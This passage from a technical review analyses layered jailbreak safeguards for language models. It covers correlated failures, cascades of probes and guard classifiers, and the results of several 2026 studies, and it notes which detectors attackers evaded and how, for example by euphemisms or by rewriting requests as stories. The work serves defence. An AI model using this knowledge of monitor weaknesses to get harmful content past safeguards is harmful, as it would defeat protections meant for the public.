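The same reasoning applies if A is the protected model and its failures are harmful answers. Separating the developers of two systems removes some shared mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that common influences, including the attacks themselves, would still make the failures positively correlated. A designer can get fewer joint failures than independence would give by choosing a second system that is strong where the first is weak. They therefore recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack. An overall average can hide complementary strengths, and it changes whenever attackers change their methods.

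Research on combining classifiers shows that correlation alone can be a poor guide to how much a combination helps. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of how differently classifiers err, including φ. In simulations where the classifiers were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally correlated, teams with lower correlations gained more from voting, and negative correlations were better than independence. But the measures predicted these gains poorly on real data. Across 14,700 teams of three classifiers for breast tumours, no measure had a rank correlation above 0.47 with the team's gain over its best member.

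Kuncheva and Whitaker combined each team's outputs in several ways, including voting and averaging, whereas either the detector or the model can stop a jailbreak alone. Of the ten measures, the double-fault measure is directly useful here because it is the joint failure rate, the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong.

### Three ways to compare safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose study appeared in August 2026, point out that security guidance recommends stacking safeguards without having measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs. An attacker who adapts to each safeguard makes this harder to measure, because the prompt that gets past one may never reach another. They therefore separate three quantities:

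| Quantity | Prompts compared | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | A different prompt for each safeguard, optimised against it | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both? |
| Co-failure | The same prompt for both safeguards | Do both fail on one prompt? |
| Residual success | Prompts optimised against the whole stack | How often does an attack on the deployed system work? |

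None of these can substitute for another. For example, two safeguards could both be vulnerable to the same bomb-making request, even though each blocks the prompt that defeats the other.

The researchers tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards were the guard model, the probes on a middle and an early layer, and the anomalous-token statistic mentioned earlier, plus a filter for improbable text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a perturbation aggregator. The aggregator is a version of SmoothLLM that alters four copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority. They set the thresholds of the filter, the statistic and the probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. An automated search then attacked each safeguard with the same 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs.

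In these tests, a safeguard fails when the attacker gets a harmful answer from the model behind it. The model's own weaknesses therefore count as failures of every safeguard, which makes some correlation between the safeguards' failures almost inevitable.

### The baseline from repeated attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguard, to measure how much correlation to expect even when safeguards have no effect. The runs differed only in their random choices, and the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564. They average 0.620, so the failures of two safeguards that do nothing would have about that correlation.

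The correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.620, but by no more than 0.026. The baseline's three values were spread over 0.094, and the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.343 wide, so no pair measurably exceeded the baseline. The correlations are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. When one of the researchers relabelled some of the answers by hand, the baseline was 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

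Much of the correlation comes from some requests being easier to jailbreak than others. A partial correlation estimates how much would remain between safeguards 1 and 2 if every request were equally difficult:

$$\varphi_{12\cdot d} = \frac{\varphi_{12} - \varphi_{1d}\,\varphi_{2d}}{\sqrt{(1-\varphi_{1d}^2)(1-\varphi_{2d}^2)}}$$

Here $d$ measures how easily the request succeeds with no safeguard, and $\varphi_{1d}$ and $\varphi_{2d}$ are each safeguard's correlation with it. If both were 0.7, for example, controlling for difficulty would reduce a raw correlation of 0.585 to about 0.19. In the experiment, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the raw correlation. In a statistical model of all the runs, the share was 83%.

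The two probes had the highest correlation, 0.646, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found little evidence that they detect harm in similar ways. The middle-layer probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.643 for the early-layer probe. The early-layer probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart (0.866), so it was largely detecting topics. Neither probe blocked any of the 300 prompts optimised against it on Vicuna.

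Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected safeguards to fail together because they all surround the same model. Their results can be explained without this, but they don't rule it out. To test it, researchers would need to change the shared model while keeping the safeguards and attack difficulty the same. The Llama 2 tests don't do this, because the researchers had to retrain the probes and the attacks succeeded far less often.

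### The same 800 prompts

To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from searches against each of the seven safeguards and the unprotected model, then tested every safeguard on all of them. The last column below shows the correlation between the record of harmful answers with the safeguard in place and the record without it, so a value of 1 means the safeguard made no difference.

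| Safeguard around Vicuna | Prompts blocked | Harmful answers | Correlation with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Improbable-text filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Anomalous-token statistic | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
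| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The filter and the early-layer probe work in almost entirely different ways, but their failures were perfectly correlated because neither blocked anything. Comparing the two without the unprotected model would have made them look like close substitutes, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including it in such tests.

The correlations in that column differ from the co-failure correlation in the formula, which compares a detector's misses with the model's own failures and can also be calculated from the published figures. The guard missed 14 of the 800 prompts, and Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 11 of those. That is 79%, close to the 73.5% for all 800 prompts, and gives a φ of about 0.02. For the middle-layer probe, φ is about 0.05. Both detectors' misses were therefore nearly unrelated to Vicuna's failures, but this is of little use in the probe,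 which missed 770 of the prompts.

On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but attack results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.965 with results without a safeguard. Almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomalous-token statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation with the results without a safeguard was 0.520, so it stopped many attacks that would have worked.

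These correlations also limit how many successful attacks each detector can have blocked. If a detector only blocks prompts and leaves the other answers unchanged, then

$$\varphi_0^2 = \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the correlation with no safeguard, and $p$ and $p'$ are the attack's success rates without and with the detector. For the probe, $0.965^2$ is 0.93, so it reduced the odds of success by about 7% and blocked at most 7% of the successful attacks. If a fifth of the 800 prompts would have jailbroken unprotected Llama 2, the co-failure correlation would be about 0.6 for the probe and −0.3 for the statistic.

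The probe is therefore a clear example of an internal detector that mostly blocks prompts the model already refuses. It blocked none of the 100 prompts that the attacker had optimised to get past it. The statistic looks better here partly because the attacker had optimised most of the 800 prompts against something other than the probe.

The perturbation aggregator also behaved differently on the two models. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on prompts optimised against the unprotected model, it lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama 2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. On prompts optimised against the aggregator, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42% without it and 53% with it. That increase could be chance (p = 0.09). Another plausible explanation is that altering a prompt makes the model less likely to refuse, so most of the altered copies get an answer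 and the aggregator returns one of those instead of a refusal.

### Strong detectors and rare failures

Correlation is hard to measure when either the detector or the model rarely fails. In the matched experiment, Llama Guard apparently missed only one of the 100 wrapped requests, and that attack failed against Llama. This gives a φ of −0.06. If that attack had succeeded, φ would have been 0.16.

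On Vicuna, the correlations between Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model and the other six safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110. These values are low because attacks rarely got past the guard, so they aren't good evidence that its weaknesses differ from the others'. On Llama 2, the correlation between the guard's own results in two runs was −0.014, −0.010 or 0.704, depending on which two runs the researchers compared. Correlations are therefore least informative for detectors that attacks rarely get past, which are the ones an operator would most want to use.

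The baseline was also unstable on Llama 2, where attacks succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests without a safeguard. Its three values were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The first two runs produced only the first value, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. The third run added the other two values, which lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded that average. The values vary too much for the comparison to support a conclusion about Llama 2.

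A low failure rate under one attack doesn't guarantee a low rate under another. On Vicuna, for example, the guard's failure rate was 3% under the automated search but 19% under the attack in which a language model revised the prompt. The language-model attack tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the search, so its success can't be explained by trying more candidates. Over three runs, 55 attempts got past the guard only with the language-model attack and 6 only with the search.

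The guard also gave little benefit against the second type of attack, lowering the success rate from 22% to about 19%, compared with a drop of about 71 points for the first type. The prompts with and without the guard came from separate searches, so these differences don't measure its effect on identical prompts. Still, an operator who had tested only the first type would have greatly overestimated the guard. The main result about pairs held for the second type, since only one of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded the baseline, by 0.030.

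### Attacks on the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked several combinations of safeguards directly. They compared the results with an estimate that an operator could make by testing each safeguard separately and counting a request as successful only if it got past all of them.

| Stack | Estimated success | Measured success | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
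| Six without the guard, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Filter and token statistic, Vicuna | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes, Vicuna | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt, Vicuna | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and aggregator, Vicuna | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six without the guard, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

The estimate was too optimistic for every stack in the table, although the difference for the seven-member stack on Vicuna is too small to mean much. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six-member stack on Vicuna improved on its strongest member by about 7 points, but the estimated improvement was 17. On Llama 2, none of the 300 attacks on the seven-member stack succeeded.

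Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards, but the randomness of the attack could explain much of them. A search sometimes misses a request that it could have jailbroken, and the estimate then credits the safeguard with stopping it. The joint-failure formula shows how large this effect can be. For two attack runs with no safeguard, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, it gives

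$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

Two safeguards that do nothing would therefore get an estimated attack success rate of 67%, even though attacks on them would succeed 74% of the time. The estimates for the first three pairs in the table are close to 67%. The gaps between estimated and actual success rates are a good reason not to combine results from separate attacks, but they are weak evidence that the safeguards interfere with one another.

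### False refusals in a stack

The tests on harmless prompts, which involve no search, provide better evidence of interactions. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked a harmless prompt or the model refused it. On 100 harmless prompts designed to resemble the harmful ones, the refusal-encouraging prompt raised Vicuna's false refusal rate from 8% to 39%, compared with 26% for the guard model.

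When the seven safeguards were tested individually, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts, so an operator would predict that the whole stack would refuse 60%. It refused 83%, made up of every prompt that any safeguard had refused individually and 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the refusal-encouraging prompt and the perturbation aggregator together cause refusals that neither causes alone, since both change how the model generates its answer.

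Overlap is desirable for false refusals, because two safeguards that refuse the same harmless prompt cost the user only one answer. If the members refused independently at rates $r_1$ to $r_7$, the predicted rate would be higher:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{7}(1-r_i) \approx 0.81$$

The members' refusals overlapped enough to lower this figure to 0.60, partly because every safeguard's rate includes the 8% that Vicuna refuses anyway. The interactions raised the figure by more than the overlap lowered it.

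The predicted refusal rate was 90% for 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which sound more alarming, but the full stack refused 398 of them. Removing the guard model hardly reduced refusals of harmless prompts. The stack still refused 82% of the 100 matched ones, while 57% of attacks succeeded.

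## What is gained by using both kinds of detector?

The seven-member stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused 83% of harmless prompts, partly because any one member could block a prompt. An operator with two detectors can instead average their scores, or use the one that needs less compute to select which prompts the other checks. The rule for combining detectors affects the compute needed, the number of false alarms and what an attacker has to do to get through.

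### Three ways to combine two detectors

If the operator blocks a prompt whenever either detector flags it, an attack has to get past both. But two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together flag between 1% and 2%, so keeping the combined rate within 1% usually means making at least one of them flag fewer prompts. That detector may then miss many more attacks. The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2 caught only about half as many attacks with a 1% limit on false alarms as with a 5% limit.

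Averaging uses a single threshold on a combined score:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the detectors' scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the first detector. This rule can block a prompt that scores moderately high on both detectors, even if neither would flag it alone.

Using both detectors helps more when their scores are less correlated. Suppose each detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both attacks and harmless prompts, and attacks score 2 points higher on average. Averaging the two scores keeps the 2-point gap but reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores within each group. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

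| Correlation between scores | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as one detector alone) | 37% |
| 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0 | 69% |

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens every prompt and sends the suspicious ones to an expensive detector, which makes the decision. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per prompt, the second costs $C_2$, and the first stage escalates a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the average cost is about

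$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

because attacks are too rare to affect it much. Suppose a probe costs 0.1 units and a guard model costs 100. The probe escalates 10% of harmless prompts and 95% of attacks, so the cascade costs $0.1 + 0.10 \times 100 = 10.1$ units per prompt. Used alone, the guard blocks 1% of harmless prompts and 90% of attacks. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the guard blocks 1% of the escalated tenth, or 0.1% of all harmless prompts.

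The operator can then set the guard to flag more prompts, for example at a threshold where the guard alone would block 10% of harmless prompts and 98% of attacks.

| Arrangement | Cost | Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 100 | 1% | 90% |
| Cascade, usual guard threshold | 10.1 | 0.1% | 85.5% |
| Cascade, looser guard threshold | 10.1 | 1% | 93.1% |

The cascade with the looser threshold catches more attacks than the guard alone and uses a tenth of the compute, but only because the probe's errors are unrelated to the guard's. If the probe escalated every harmless prompt that the guard would wrongly block, the cascade would reach its 1% limit on false positives at the guard's usual threshold. The threshold then couldn't be loosened, and the cascade would catch at most 90% of attacks.

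Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic reported a small effect of this kind in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained detectors that read only the prompt, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, without any averaging. The researchers think the first stage removed more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct catches. The second stage was a fine-tuned version of the protected model, so two detectors can make usefully different errors even when they share a base model with each other and with the model they protect.

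However, the second stage never checks a prompt that gets past the first, which uses less compute. Nobody had attacked these detectors directly, and the researchers warn that the improvement might disappear if someone did.

### Anthropic's probe and external classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and attackers got round them by, for example, having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". In the newer system, an external classifier checks the prompt first, then reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. A probe also scores the model's activations at every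 token of the prompt and the answer.

The probe is linear and uses all the model's layers. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem when a harmful exchange has a harmless opening. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat that opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weight each position's training error as follows:

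$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that the probe scores low get very little weight, so it can give the opening a low score with little penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight.

The most useful experiment compares the probe, the external classifiers and their combinations on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The probe read Claude Sonnet 4, the protected model. The small external classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one from a model about a third as large. The researchers set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. An attack counted as successful if it drew a harmful answer and the detector never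 flagged the exchange.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. It did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, substantially below that of either alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test data, which overstates how well all the pairs perform, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe paired with the small classifier.

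Extra computation can't explain this result, because the probe adds almost none and the extra-small classifier adds much more. Better training data probably doesn't explain it either. The detectors learned from the same synthetic exchanges, and the probe used only about a quarter of them. Its labels were scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, but yes-or-no labels worked about as well. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the small classifier's scores than the extra-small classifier's scores did, as one would expect if the gain came from the detectors making different errors.

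That still doesn't establish that the probe's advantage comes from reading the protected model. The probe was already a better detector than the extra-small classifier, so it might have been the better partner even with equally correlated errors. It also used the activations of a Sonnet model, from a larger class than Haiku, so it benefited from computation the protected model had already done. A probe on another model of Sonnet's size would separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. If the red-teamers wrote their attacks while facing external classifiers, the test also favoured the probe, because they hadn't yet tried to evade it.

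Combining detectors can help even without any internal signal. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.747 on unfamiliar prompts for an ensemble of small external networks, compared with 0.650 for a single version.

### The system on live traffic

In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges were not flagged.

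Cunningham and colleagues compare a system that includes a probe with three that don't. They count an attack as a serious breach if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Relative cost | Red-team attempts | Serious breaches | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
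| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Using both kinds of detector clearly saves a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation when run on Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but this is relative to the original system's published rate of 0.38%. The cascade of two external classifiers refused slightly less traffic than the version with a probe, so the probe doesn't seem to have reduced false refusals.

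The evidence for greater robustness is much weaker. If the system with the probe had been as easy to breach as the cascade of external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 serious breaches on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The two systems also guarded different models.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. But not every probe that reads those representations is hard to evade. Neither of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna blocked any of the prompts optimised against it. Their attacker could check prompts against the probe while optimising them, though, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had only API access to the defended model.

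### Google DeepMind's probe and prompted model

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of two detectors that examine only the prompt, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is a probe that reads a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the second is a Gemini model instructed to classify the prompt. When the second model is also Flash, both stages share the protected model's weights. The second stage still makes a separate judgement, because it reads the prompt under different instructions.

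Prompts to Gemini can run to a million tokens, so a short harmful request may disappear in an average over the whole text. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. For one of its attention heads, the score is:

$$s(x) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

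Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is a learned weight that depends on the token's activation. This probe missed 3% of the same attacks, although its training data contained only shorter material: ordinary requests, harmless security questions, cyberattack requests and conversations of both kinds. Training another probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

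The cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini. The table compares the error rates of the probe alone and Gemini alone.

| Error | Probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
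| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and long attacks than Flash, but Flash missed about half as many of the attacks hidden in stories or conversations. Kramár and colleagues scored the detectors by a weighted total of their errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower total than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

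Here again, the gain doesn't seem to come from computation alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the second stage made the results worse, and Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost. But most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers found the best settings using the test data. They say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

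### Refusal and harm features in AlignTree

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, combined two signals from inside the protected model, with no external classifier. One is the projection of the last token's activation onto the refusal direction at every layer. The other comes from support vector machines that estimate the probability of harm from activations at the first three and last five tokens. They trained one for each of these tokens at each layer and kept the most accurate, half as many as the model has layers. For a model with $L$ layers, the features are:

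$$F(x) = \left(\frac{h_1 \cdot r}{\|r\|}, \ldots, \frac{h_L \cdot r}{\|r\|},\; p_1, \ldots, p_{L/2}\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the last token's activation at layer $\ell$, $r$ is the refusal direction, and each $p$ is one of the harm probabilities. A random forest of 50 small decision trees makes the final decision.

The ablation used separate forests, each trained on one kind of feature. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first for requests to write malware and then for prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions.

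| Model | No detector | Refusal features | Harm features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91 / 50 | 89 / 52 | 33 / 46 | 4 / 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 / 43 | 5 / 44 | 2 / 20 | 5 / 18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 / 50 | 21 / 54 | 26 / 37 | 10 / 40 |

The refusal features alone hardly improved on the model's own behaviour, as one would expect from a detector that mainly repeats the model's decisions. The harm features alone improved on it much more in most cases. Adding the refusal features to the harm features still cut successful malware requests from 33% to 4% on Qwen and from 26% to 10% on Gemma, so a signal that is nearly useless alone can evidently make another more useful to a classifier. The combination was slightly worse than the harm features alone in two of the six comparisons, but by margins small enough to be chance.

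The ablation doesn't cleanly separate refusal from harm. Both kinds of feature come from the same harmful and harmless prompts. The harm classifiers also read more tokens and can learn curved boundaries. Using several refusal directions instead of one also lowered the success rate of malware requests on Qwen to 29%, slightly below the rate for harm features alone. The false-alarm tests used commonsense and science questions, which the combined detector almost never blocked, so they can't show whether some versions caught more attacks because they had looser thresholds.

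### Pairing a guard with a score trained on success

AlignTree's refusal features suggest that a detector that reads only the model's refusal signal adds little protection. An internal score trained on which attacks succeed, like the one Luo and colleagues built, might complement an external classifier better. None of these studies tests that pairing, so this is an inference.

The two scores would estimate different parts of the risk:

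$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful request}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{harmful request})$$

Suppose a guard gives prompt A a 30% chance of being a harmful request and prompt B a 60% chance. The success score estimates the chance of a harmful answer if the request is harmful, which is 90% for A and 5% for B. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of 27% for A and 3% for B, so the operator should block A first. A refusal reader would probably score B higher, because the model is likely to refuse it. Averaging that score with the guard's would put B even further above A.

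An operator could get part of the same benefit by reversing a refusal reader, treating a low refusal signal as a warning after the guard flags a prompt as suspicious. On the wrapped harmful requests in Luo and colleagues' experiment, reversing the internal harm score would raise its AUROC for predicting the outcome from 0.220 to 0.780, compared with 0.930 for the score trained on success. Without the guard, this rule would flag ordinary harmless prompts, which also have low refusal signals.

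The pairing would help least when the guard is confidently wrong. If the guard gives a request in cipher a 1% chance of being harmful, the estimated risk can't exceed 1%, whatever the success score. A harm reader could help more in that case, provided the protected model has decoded the request by the time the detector reads its activations. A success score might also fail on unfamiliar kinds of attack, as Kirch and colleagues' probes often did.
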